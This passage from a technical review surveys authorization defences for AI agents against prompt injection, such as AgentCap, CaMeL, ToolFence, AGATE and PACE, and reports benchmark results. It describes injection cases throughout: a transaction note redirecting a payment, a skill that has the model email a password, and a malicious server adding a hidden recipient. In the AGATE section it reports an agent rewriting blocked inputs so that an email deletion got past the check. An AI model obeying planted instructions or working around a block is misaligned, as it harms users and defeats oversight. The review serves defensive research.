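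*Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an extension that lets a company grant its employees access to MCP servers through its central login system. Employees see fewer consent prompts, but the company approves access long before anyone knows what an agent will do with it.

### One authorization for many callers

Some servers don't check who is calling. Huang, Dai and colleagues (March 2026) call this problem caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. For example, a server may log in to the messaging service Slack once, with a powerful token, and then carry out calls from anyone who can reach it. A stranger can then post messages without stealing a password, because the server uses its own stored authorization for the stranger's calls, which makes it a confused deputy.

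The team examined 6,137 servers written in Python and JavaScript. Its program traced the code from each tool to sensitive operations, such as running a command, and searched that path for an authorization check. If the code was unclear, the program called the tool to see whether it would run. The team classified 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure, a figure that combines three problems.

| Problem | Servers |
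|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, whose result the server stores and reuses | 242 |
| Checks during use that are partial or rely on stored results | 1,639 |

The rows add up to more than the 2,846 insecure servers, presumably because some servers have several problems. Plain reuse of a single check affects only about 4% of the collection, although the last row also includes some reuse. The paper lists 2,554 secure servers, which leaves 737 with no result. Of the 5,400 servers with a result, 53% are insecure.

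The danger depends on who can reach each server. Under MCP's rules, local servers should not use the login process described above, so a local server without a check may be safe if only the user's own application can contact it. The attacks in the study work only if a stranger can send calls to the server, for instance over a network. In a separate check of 87 popular projects, the team found eight with flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

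Huang and colleagues blame the servers' developers, not the MCP specification. Every request since the July revision has carried details about the client, but these don't solve the problem because the client supplies them itself.

### How AgentCap issues and checks a token

AgentCap places three programs between the agent and its MCP servers: a wrapper that receives the model's tool calls, a policy engine that decides whether to allow them, and a gateway that forwards them. For each call, the model must declare an intent from a fixed list, such as `pay_bill`. The policy engine issues a token only if the call meets these seven conditions.

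| Condition | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|
| AgentCap has not suspended the agent | The agent has repeatedly made forbidden requests |
| The policy lists the tool | Nobody has written a rule for it |
| Protected inputs have an acceptable source | The payee's account number appears only on a web page |
| The policy permits the declared intent for this tool | The agent wants to send money in order to "summarize" |
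| The agent's trust score is high enough | The score has dropped after an earlier refusal |
| The agent holds valid tokens for any required earlier steps | It has not checked the balance before paying |
| The new token would not complete a forbidden combination | The agent can already read customer records and now wants to send messages outside |

The token is a signed list of 13 fields:

τ = ⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩.

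| Fields | Content |
|---|---|
| u, s | The agent and the session |
| a, r, i | The action, the resource and the declared intent |
| q, e, b | The time of issue, the time of expiry and the number of calls allowed |
| θ | The agent's trust score at the time of issue |
| P, G | The required earlier steps and the groups used to detect forbidden combinations |
| j, ρ | The token's identifier and the matching entry in the audit log |

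The signature prevents anyone from altering these fields, but it can't show what has happened since the token was issued. The gateway therefore checks whether the token has expired or been revoked, and how many calls remain, before forwarding a call. It also checks that the right agent is presenting the token and that the call matches the token's action and resource. In Suresh and Gao's tests, issuing a token took about 67 microseconds and checking it took about 80.

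None of the token's 13 fields contains the payee or the amount. The policy engine checks the payee's source before it issues the token, but the gateway's published checks do not compare the payee again. The token alone would permit a payment to anyone, so AgentCap relies on the wrapper to submit exactly the call that the engine approved. This is reasonable if the wrapper is trustworthy, as the paper assumes.

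The trust score starts at 0.8. Each refusal or suspicious result multiplies it by 0.7, so three in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. With the default settings, the agent loses the right to make changes after the second, and AgentCap suspends it after the third. A normal result raises the score by 1% of the difference between the score and 1.

### Delegation that can only narrow

Large tasks often involve several agents, for example a supervisor that divides the work among others. In AgentCap, an agent can receive information from another without gaining its permissions. To share a permission, the supervisor must sign a new token for the worker, derived from its own. If d is the number of further times a token may be passed on, and a prime marks the worker's token, then

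a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

Suppose the supervisor's token allows five reads of a customer database in the next minute and can be passed on twice more. The worker can get at most five reads, which expire no later than the supervisor's, and can pass the permission on at most once. The worker can't write to the database, and no agent in another session can use the token.

The gateway follows the chain of signatures back to the token that the policy engine issued. It checks every link for revocation, so revoking the supervisor's token also stops the worker. In two of Suresh and Gao's test scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated permission or use it in an unrelated session.

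These conditions require the resource to stay the same, so a supervisor with access to the whole database can't give a worker access to just one record. They also apply b′ ≤ b to each worker separately. A supervisor with one remaining call could therefore give one call to each of two workers, unless AgentCap also counts their calls against the supervisor's total, which the published conditions don't require.

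### A bank transfer

Suresh and Gao publish part of their policy for a banking agent, including the rule for sending money.

| Line in the policy | Effect |
|---|---|
| `action: write`, `resource: "bank_account/transfers"` | The token covers only changes to transfers |
| `intent: [pay_bill, send_payment]` | The agent must declare one of these intents |
| `trust: >= 0.8` | The trust score must be at least 0.8 |
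| `requires: [get_balance]` | The agent must hold a valid token for checking the balance |
| `ttl: 30s`, `budget: 1` | The token allows one call within 30 seconds |
| `deny_groups: [financial_write]` | Other rules can forbid certain permissions alongside this one |
| `bound_params: [recipient]` | The payee must appear in a trusted source |

Suppose a user writes, "Pay my $80 electricity bill to account 1111." The agent checks the balance and reads the recent transactions. One is a one-cent payment from a stranger, who used the transaction note to instruct the agent to pay account 9999 instead. AgentCap has recorded that 1111 came from the user's request, which is trusted under the policy, and that 9999 came from a transaction note, which is not trusted.

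| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $80 to 1111 before checking the balance | Refused | A required step is missing |
| Pay $80 to 1111 after checking the balance | Token issued | All conditions hold |
| Use the same token again | Refused by the gateway | No calls remain |
| Pay $80 to 9999 | Refused | The payee appears only in untrusted text |
| Pay $8,000 to 1111 because a note gives that amount | Token issued | The rule does not protect the amount |

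AgentCap blocks the payment to 9999 without having to detect that the note is an attack. Even if the note misleads the model into declaring `pay_bill`, the account number still has no trusted source. If the user had also typed 9999, the payment would go ahead, because AgentCap rejects a value only when all of its sources are untrusted.

The inflated payment would help a dishonest payee, such as a company that sends a false bill. Adding the amount to the protected inputs would stop such payments, but would also block payment of an honest bill whose amount appears only in an email.

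The one-call limit also applies to each token, not to the whole task. None of the seven conditions counts earlier payments, so the agent could request a second token and pay the same bill twice.

The trust threshold creates another difficulty. If the agent first tries to pay 9999, the refusal lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.56. The legitimate payment to 1111 then fails too, because it requires 0.8. The score after n normal results would be

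1 − 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ,

which first reaches 0.8 when n = 79. Taken literally, then, one planted note could stop an agent from paying bills for a long time. The agents in the experiments completed most of their tasks under attack, so the full policy or its settings may be more forgiving.

### Results on two sets of attacks

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones in banking, travel, Slack and office work. They also used the 1,054 attacked cases in InjecAgent, another set of prompt injection tests, and created 51 cases without attacks from its tasks. The arrows in the table show how the results changed when they added AgentCap.

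| Test and model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Change in tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | −5.9 points |

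Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes could be due to chance. The losses without attacks are three and seven of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and six and three of the 51 InjecAgent cases. The reductions in attack success are too large to be due to chance. Both models are older than the leading models of late 2026, and GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off.

Three kinds of attack still worked on GPT-4o. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which involves no tool call for AgentCap to block. Others used an input that the policy did not protect, or a value from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies, with the same gaps, so its score of zero partly reflects how the model responded to these particular attacks, and another attacker might still succeed.

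Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, then left them unchanged during the tests. For InjecAgent, they also used the benchmark's list of which tool each task legitimately needs. They did not write rules against particular attack texts, but they knew every legitimate task in advance. A company that deploys an assistant can't know this, so it would probably have to accept looser rules or more refusals.

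The same difference affects the comparison with Progent, a 2025 system that also restricts tool calls with rules outside the model. The agent's own model wrote Progent's rules for each task as it came up. Progent's agents completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and 59.6% under attack, compared with 78.4% and 74.9% for AgentCap with GPT-4o. Progent also let more attacks through. Its generated rules often allowed only the inputs the model had expected, which blocked legitimate calls with other inputs. The comparison therefore partly measures the advantage of rules written by people who had seen the tasks.

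### The declared intent and the trust labels

The model itself supplies the declared intent, so checking it does not verify the user's purpose. An agent that follows a planted instruction to send money can truthfully declare `send_payment`, which the bank policy permits. The check only prevents the agent from using a token issued for one declared purpose for another, and Suresh and Gao acknowledge that the intent is not evidence of good behaviour. None of their five test scenarios isolates the intent check, so it is unclear whether it contributes anything beyond the other conditions.

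Most of the protection against a false payee comes from the trust labels, which people must assign. Suppose the user writes, "Pay the bill in bill.txt," and the account number appears only in that file. If the policy labels files as untrusted, AgentCap refuses a payment the user clearly wanted, but labeling them as trusted lets anyone who can edit the file choose the payee. The policy author needs to specify that this file may supply a payee for this request, which a general label for files can't do.

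AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy for mistakes before anyone uses the policy. It found that no agent could delete a customer under the team's own customer-service policy, because the rule for deletion required a permission that another rule excluded. The banking policy had contained a similar mistake. The program can also warn that an agent could hold both permission to read sensitive data and permission to send messages. But it can't detect that someone has trusted the wrong field.

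AgentCap also cannot control what a server does after it receives a permitted call. It would have approved the calls to postmark-mcp, which added the hidden recipient only after receiving them.

### Other ways to grant authority

Three other designs also keep the final decision away from the model that reads untrusted text. One is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 and which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) extend in *CaMeLoT*. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) and *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describe the two newer designs.

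| Design | What the permission applies to | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | A type of action, for one or a few calls | People, in a policy for all tasks |
| CaMeL | Each piece of data | People write the policies; the system tracks the data |
| ToolFence | A tool call with approved sources for its inputs | A model, from the user's request |
| AGATE | An exact request, for a limited number of uses | The operator's settings and the user's approvals |

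#### CaMeL

CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted material and extracts values from it, but can't call tools. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan reads the messages in a channel, has the second model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a message. An instruction planted in the channel can't add a step to the plan and can only make the second model return the wrong address.

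To deal with a wrong address, CaMeL tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. It calls these tags capabilities, another meaning of the word, and they work much like Denning's classes. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the tags against a policy and allows or refuses the call. For example, it can refuse to send private data to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted message.

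This protection can slow agents down and reduce the number of ordinary tasks they complete. Li and colleagues, who developed ToolFence, tested it and CaMeL on AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max. Neither defence let any attack succeed, but agents completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 64.3% with ToolFence and 66.3% without a defence. On 200 cases, CaMeL took an average of 81.7 seconds, compared with 10.3 with ToolFence and 6.3 without a defence. CaMeL's developers might have configured it better.

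CaMeL normally checks each call just before it runs, so it may discover a forbidden step only after much of the work is done. CaMeLoT instead checks the whole plan first. It converts the plan into a map of all the orders in which its steps could happen and searches the map for a path that breaks a rule, much as the verifier in model-carrying code searched a program's model. One rule for payments is

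always: if the plan calls `send_money`, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data.

CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, for example that a security team's agent always closes or passes on an incident ticket. If a plan fails, CaMeLoT describes the offending path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops and may include paths that never occur, so CaMeLoT can reject a safe plan. Values known only during the run still need CaMeL's original checks.

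#### ToolFence

ToolFence uses a model to turn each request into permissions, so nobody has to write a policy for every task. The model receives the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, but no web pages or other untrusted material. For each sensitive input, it specifies either an exact value from the request or the source that may supply the value. A permission to pay the bill in bill.txt could allow a payee from that file and reject one from a transaction note.

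A fixed program then compares each call with these permissions and counts how often the agent has used them. A permission for one payment covers one payment in the whole task, whereas AgentCap's limit applies to each token. If no permission matches a call, a second model judges whether the user's request needs the call, and may add a permission. Li and colleagues tested what each part contributes, using Llama 3.3 70B and a set of attacks on agents' inputs and stored memories.

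| Version | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Judgements by a model per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| A model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| ToolFence without checks on inputs | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
| ToolFence without added permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |

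Without the checks on inputs, an attacker could keep the expected tool and change only the payee, and attacks succeeded almost five times as often. When the second model was removed, ToolFence blocked legitimate steps that the first model had not predicted, and agents completed fewer tasks than with no defence.

Attackers can also exploit the second model, which acts as the judge. AgentLAB is a set of attacks that unfold over many steps. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of them succeeded against ToolFence, down from 76.3% without a defence. Attackers spread their instructions over several records until a harmful action looked like a necessary part of the task, and the judge sometimes approved a permission that was too broad. A person would have the same difficulty with such convincing evidence.

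In a smaller test, all five unauthorized calls that passed ToolFence's strictest checks came from one banking task. The user had been deceived, and their request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. AgentCap would have trusted that number too, because it also judges a value by its origin and treats the user's request as a trusted source.

#### AGATE

AGATE's approvals are stricter than AgentCap's tokens because they are tied to the exact inputs of a tool call. When a user approves a request, AGATE stores a hash of the tool's name and inputs, along with the session, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses. If the agent changes the payee or the amount, the hash no longer matches and the agent needs a new approval. The operator can also grant permissions in advance, with limits on each payment and on the total.

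By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses. AGATE also keeps a list of recent actions and their targets. If the agent repeats an action on the same target, AGATE asks for approval again, even if the earlier approval still has uses left. This should make reusable approvals less risky for payments.

An approval must come from the application the user is working in, never from text that the agent reads. In one test, a file contained a false claim that the user had permanently approved certain refunds. When the operator had not permitted any tools in advance, AGATE refused the refund because there was no real approval. If the operator had broadly permitted the refund tool, the same check would have allowed the call, and only AGATE's separate check on data could have stopped it.

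That check compares outgoing text with material the agent has read and can block a match even when the action has been approved. It can catch an agent that copies a password into a web address. But copying text is also normal in office work, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, AGATE refused at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios.

The check also missed altered text. In one run, a forged approval led the agent to try to delete emails permanently. AGATE blocked the call because its inputs matched untrusted material. The agent then rewrote the inputs, and its next call reached the deletion tool. The tool was a simulation, so the agent deleted no real emails.

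## PACE: the limits of vetting and a check before each call

AgentCap and similar systems check every call, which takes time and sometimes blocks legitimate work. An agent could skip these checks for a tool if vetting had already shown the tool was safe. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proved that some kinds of vetting evidence can never justify skipping them. It also presented a system, Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement (PACE), that makes the decision just before each call.

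### Two skills with the same code

PACE gives the example of two email skills with identical code, which calls `send_email(body)`. They differ only in the written instructions that tell the model how to compose the body. One provides a fixed template, while the other tells the model to copy a password from its context. Someone who examined only the code would find no difference, because the model writes the body.

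To define a leak, Li and colleagues compare two runs that are identical except for the secret. Let P₀ be the probabilities of everything the skill might send if the password is "apple", and P₁ the probabilities if it is "pear". The skill is safe if, in every situation an attacker could arrange,

d(P₀, P₁) ≤ δ.

Here d is the largest difference between the two runs in the probability of any event, and δ is a small permitted difference. With the fixed template, d is 0. If the model follows the malicious instruction 30% of the time, the email contains "apple" in 30% of the first kind of run and never in the second, so d is 0.3. Encoding or paraphrasing the password does not help the attacker, because d is calculated from whatever the skill sends.

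Theorem 1 concerns any procedure that uses vetting evidence to decide whether a skill's later calls still need a check. It has two conditions:

- The evidence leads to the same judgement about a safe skill and a leaking one that share their code and interface.
- The attacker can create a situation in which the leaking skill leaks more than δ once nobody checks its calls.

Under these conditions, a procedure that never permits such a leak must keep the check for both skills. The procedure has the same judgement about both, so it must treat them alike. If it dropped the check for both, the leaking skill could leak in the situation the attacker created.

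This logic is simple, so the theorem's importance depends on how often vetting fails to tell such skills apart. Vetting that relies only on evidence about code, such as the behaviour models in model-carrying code, always fails when only the prose differs. A reviewer who reads the instructions may well notice the one about the password. The theorem applies to such a reviewer only if an attacker can change the meaning of the text without changing the reviewer's verdict, and Li and colleagues do not measure how often that is possible.

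The theorem does not apply to evidence that distinguishes the two skills. Li and colleagues prove that dropping the check is safe if neither the code's output nor the model's choice of inputs depends on the secret. A tool whose code always sends the same status message would qualify. Vetting can still reject a skill outright, because the theorem only limits when vetting can exempt a skill from later checks.

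### One email in four phases

Just before a call, the system has the actual inputs, the user's request and the record of what the agent has read, and it can still stop the call. Suppose a user writes, "Email the meeting notes to anna@example.com." The agent has read the notes and a settings file that contains a password. Following the malicious skill, the model proposes an email to Anna that includes both.

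| Phase | What PACE does | The email to Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Freezes the inputs, traces their origins and lists the tool's declared effects | The address came from the user, and the effect is an outgoing message |
| Cut and certify | Looks for unsafe paths and compares the effects with the user's request | The body contains the password, which the user did not ask to send |
| Enforce | Permits, changes or blocks the call | Blocks it |
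| Finalize | Records the outcome and the origins of any results | Records that nothing was sent |

Freezing the inputs prevents the agent from changing the email after the check. PACE reads the effects from a schema that describes what each tool can do and which inputs determine those effects. The schema for `send_email` should state that the tool sends a message outside and that the recipient input determines where it goes.

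PACE derives the agent's authority only from the user's authenticated request, so text in a web page or skill cannot add to it. The resulting permission limits the purpose, resources, inputs, number of uses and duration. PACE then applies nine checks to the declared effects, including whether the request authorizes each effect, whether confidential data would leave, and whether anything relevant has changed since the agent proposed the call.

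The model wrote the email's body as new text, so nothing links it directly to the settings file. PACE therefore searches the body for protected values in several forms, including plain text, common encodings and hashes. This search can miss a secret that the model has translated, paraphrased or split into short pieces. It can also raise a false alarm when a short secret matches harmless text.

### Following values from call to call

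A value may pass through several tools before it reaches the email. PACE records the origin of each result, and the next call's check uses that record. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, tested how much such records matter with PACT, a similar monitor. PACT ranks sources by trust, with the user above a web page, and gives a combined value the lower of the two levels:

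trust(a combined with b) = min(trust(a), trust(b)).

In a controlled test, PACT blocked all attacks when it tracked the origin of values across calls, and 80% when it did not. Without this tracking, the remaining attacks could pass a planted value through an intermediate tool so that its origin was lost.

PACT also gives each input a role. If a user asks for a web page to be summarized in an email, the page may supply the body but not the recipient. In 17 scenarios where the origins were known, PACT permitted every legitimate action and blocked every attack. When Fan and colleagues rebuilt CaMeL's mechanism to judge each call as a whole, that version also blocked every attack but permitted only a third of the legitimate actions.

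An attacker can also supply a bad value through a tool that the task needs. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel. A hotel listing contains a fake flight code, and the agent uses it in an otherwise expected call to the booking tool. In the paper's system, AuthGraph, a separate model plans which tools may supply each input. This model receives only the user's request and the tool list, so the hotel listing cannot influence it. Its plan accepts flight codes only from the flight search, so AuthGraph blocks the booking. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of its tasks.

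### The minimum cut

PACE represents the origins and effects as a graph. In the graph below, the email to Anna also has an attachment from an untrusted web page. The numbers are invented penalties for removing a link.

```
user's request --> recipient ----------+
password --------> body --------- 2 ---+--> send_email -- 3 --> message sent
web page --------> attachment --- 2 ---+
```

A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no path from the password or the web page to the sent message. PACE can cut only links that belong to the pending call, because it cannot undo earlier calls. Blocking the whole call has a lower weight (3) than removing both the body and the attachment (4), so PACE blocks the call. If there were no attachment, removing the body would have a weight of only 2 and would be the better choice.

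The cheapest cut always has one of these two forms. If at least one input is unsafe, then

cost of the minimum cut = min(cost of blocking the call, total cost of removing all unsafe inputs).

If no input is unsafe, PACE cuts nothing.

In practice PACE can rarely remove an input, because the replacement must reveal nothing about the original, not even its length. The operator must also guarantee that the agent would have made the call whatever the input contained, since even the decision to send an email can reveal something about the input. By default, PACE treats this guarantee as unavailable for any call chosen by a model, and blocks the call.

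That makes path cutting very strict, because it treats everything in a file, web page or tool result that the operator has labelled untrusted as a possible source of attack. The email to Anna could fail even without the password if the notes came from such a file. In tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, software and everyday tasks, 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls (88%) contained something to cut. PACE carried out none of these calls with changed inputs.

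### The certified design and the tested version

To make the system usable, Li and colleagues tested a more permissive version than the one they prove safe.

| Situation | Certified design | Tested version |
|---|---|---|
| The path check blocks a call, but the effect check accepts it | The call stays blocked | The original call can go ahead |
| PACE changes a call to repair it | The effect check runs again | The changed call can go ahead without another check |
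| The schema describes the effects as reversible, internal and temporary | The full check applies | The call can go ahead even without authorization |

When the tested version restores a blocked call, it leaves every link in place, so an unsafe path can remain. The call has still passed the effect check, but the proof that no recorded path from protected data can complete over a whole task applies only to the certified design. All the experiments used the tested version, so they do not measure how much useful work the certified design would permit.

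*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that is stricter about changed calls. It carries out an action only if the permissions for the action's inputs, its exact effect and the call itself all refer to the same final record of the action. In 400 programming runs, agents using the system safely completed 231 tasks, with no observed violations.

### Results on eight benchmarks

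Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight sets of attacks with three models: Qwen-3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-5.6-luna. In 79 comparisons, each covering one type of attack on one model, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62, tied for the lowest in 14 and had a higher rate than another defence in three. In two of those three, agents with the other defence completed far fewer tasks than those with PACE, and in the third they completed moderately fewer.

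The table shows the results on AgentDojo. Each attack success rate is for the type of attack that worked best against that system.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PACE | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, PACE | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0% | 0.3% | 62.6% | 59.7% | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 5.1% | 28.1% | 75.7% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
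| gpt-5.6-luna | 100% | 8.1% | 36.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% | 57.0% |

PACE reduces attacks. Across the full benchmarks, it lowered task completion by at most 2.9 percentage points. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, completion rose by 8 to 14 points.

The comparison with other defences is less reliable. CaMeL blocked every attack in tests by ToolFence's developers and on all five models that Fan and colleagues tried. Its protection should depend little on which model it uses, so the 28% and 36% here suggest a problem with the setup or with how the tests counted attacks. Five of the published figures for CaMeL on one benchmark also appear to be a copying error, because they are identical to those for an unrelated defence on another benchmark. The apparent error does not affect the count of 62, because other defences tied with PACE in those comparisons anyway.

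As with AgentCap, the team prepared PACE's policies and schemas for these particular benchmarks. It developed them from the benchmarks' tools, task formats and development tests, and froze them before the final runs.

### Which parts did the work

To measure what each part of PACE contributes, the team tested path cutting, the effect check and adjustments to how calls are carried out in all eight combinations, using 1,167 cases from the benchmarks. The table gives five of the combinations. PASB tests attacks on a personal assistant, including its memory, and MCPTox uses poisoned tool descriptions.

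| Active components | AgentDojo attack success | PASB attack success | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed | MCPTox requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 41.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% | 42.2% |
| Path cutting | 0% | 31.0% | 13.6% | 0% | 78.4% |
| Effect check | 0% | 0% | 64.6% | 36.7% | 99.3% |
| Effect check and adjustments | 0% | 0% | 66.2% | 31.7% | 1.6% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 67.2% | 33.3% | 2.3% |

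The effect check provides most of the security. Path cutting alone stopped the AgentDojo attacks, but mainly by preventing the agent from doing its work. This suggests that the certified design, which cannot restore blocked calls, would complete few of these tasks.

Adding path cutting to the other two components made little measurable difference. On WASP, the full system stopped three attacks out of 24 that succeeded without path cutting, too few to draw a firm conclusion. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a security benefit unique to the full combination.

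The full system also halved the share of AgentDyn tasks completed, from 66.7% to 33.3%, whereas the same model lost only about three points on the full benchmark. The smaller set has a different mix of tasks, but such a large gap shows that the effect of PACE on task completion can vary greatly with the tasks. All these figures come from one run with Qwen-3.8-27B.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

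*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites cases where attackers adapted to defences inside the model and raised their success rate from near zero to over 90%. In its own small test of a defence outside the model, the adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one, succeeding 2.6% of the time compared with 4.2%.

For PACE, Li and colleagues selected 30 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and office tasks. Another copy of Qwen-3.8-27B saw the agent's tool calls and PACE's decisions from earlier attempts and used them to write new attacks, with up to 50 attempts at each combination. Without a defence, attacks succeeded on 21 of the 30 combinations, nine of them only with these new attacks. With PACE, none succeeded in 1,500 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for PACE's attack success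 rate is 0% to 11.4%.

The agent did not always resist the attacks itself. It tried to make the attacker's exact call 157 times, and PACE blocked every attempt.

However, all 30 goals required an action outside the authority that PACE derived from the user's request. The same is true of 375 (60%) of AgentDojo's 629 combinations of tasks and attacks. In the other 254, the request authorizes the type of action the attacker wants, so PACE must rely on its other checks. The adaptive test did not cover these harder cases, and it excluded banking, where they are the majority. A stronger attacking model might also find weaknesses that this one missed.

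### What the schema leaves out

PACE can check only the effects that a tool's schema describes. If the postmark-mcp server had a schema for sending one email to one recipient, PACE could approve the user's email to Anna, and the server would then add its hidden recipient. Li and colleagues acknowledge that PACE cannot detect undeclared reads inside a tool or further calls that the tool makes itself.

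In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the missing property tool integrity, meaning that a tool has no effects beyond its declared interface and documented behaviour. They examined six general defences for agents, including CaMeL and Progent, and found that none enforces it. These defences control which calls an agent makes but depend on the tools behaving as declared.

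Aun and colleagues demonstrated the consequence for CaMeL with a tool that kept a private email from one call and returned it in its reply to a later call. CaMeL labelled the reply public and let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked the same email when the agent tried to send it directly. The test required the operator to declare that the tool had no side effects, which CaMeL could not check.

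Most MCP tools do not provide enough information to start a schema. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that all 1,856 tools it examined described their inputs, but only 325 (18%) had annotations and 234 (13%) specified an output format. PACE refuses calls to tools without a schema, so somebody must write one for each tool. Automation can help but makes mistakes, as when Fan and colleagues inferred the roles of inputs with 87.1% accuracy and the origins of values with 77.4% accuracy on 20 real MCP tools.

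### Evidence that could support a schema

A malicious developer could write a false schema as easily as a false description, so evidence that the schema is accurate should come from someone else. Code analysis is more useful for this than it was for the two email skills. It can help establish what `send_email` does with the text of an email, although it cannot predict what text the model will write. Vetting the code could therefore support the schema, while PACE checks the inputs the model chooses.

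Shi and colleagues recommend that tools declare their side effects in a structured form, that registries show whether anyone has verified these declarations, and that clients disable tools that deviate from them. Aun and colleagues ran tests that give some idea of how well different kinds of evidence and enforcement could support such declarations. They tested the scan and trial calls on 52 handwritten malicious releases, and the other two methods on 91 variants generated by a language model.

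| Method | Result | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of disguised code | Flagged 1 of 52 | Undeclared effects that remain visible in the code |
| Three trial calls with decoy data | Flagged 28 of 52 | Effects that the trial triggers |
| List of permitted network destinations | Stopped 71 of 91 | The schema's list of destinations |
| Separate copies of the tool for different data | Stopped 91 of 91 | Limits on which data each destination can receive |

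The list of destinations stopped every variant that contacted the attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that hid data in requests to a permitted service. The method with separate copies, which Aun and colleagues call germline execution, addresses this by starting new copies of the tool from a process that has never held user data. Suppose a call includes an invoice and a salary sheet, but an outside text-recognition service may receive only the invoice. The copy that contacts the service receives only the invoice, so hidden code in it cannot send the salary sheet. Calls that needed a single copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

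This method would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp, because Postmark needed the email to deliver it. To stop it, an independent program would have had to compare the recipients in the server's request to Postmark with those in the approved call. That program would have needed its own description of Postmark's interface, including the field for blind copies.

As with ToolGuardian's facts, all this evidence applies only to the tested release. The client cannot confirm that a remote server is still running that release, so even a verified schema may be inaccurate by the next call.
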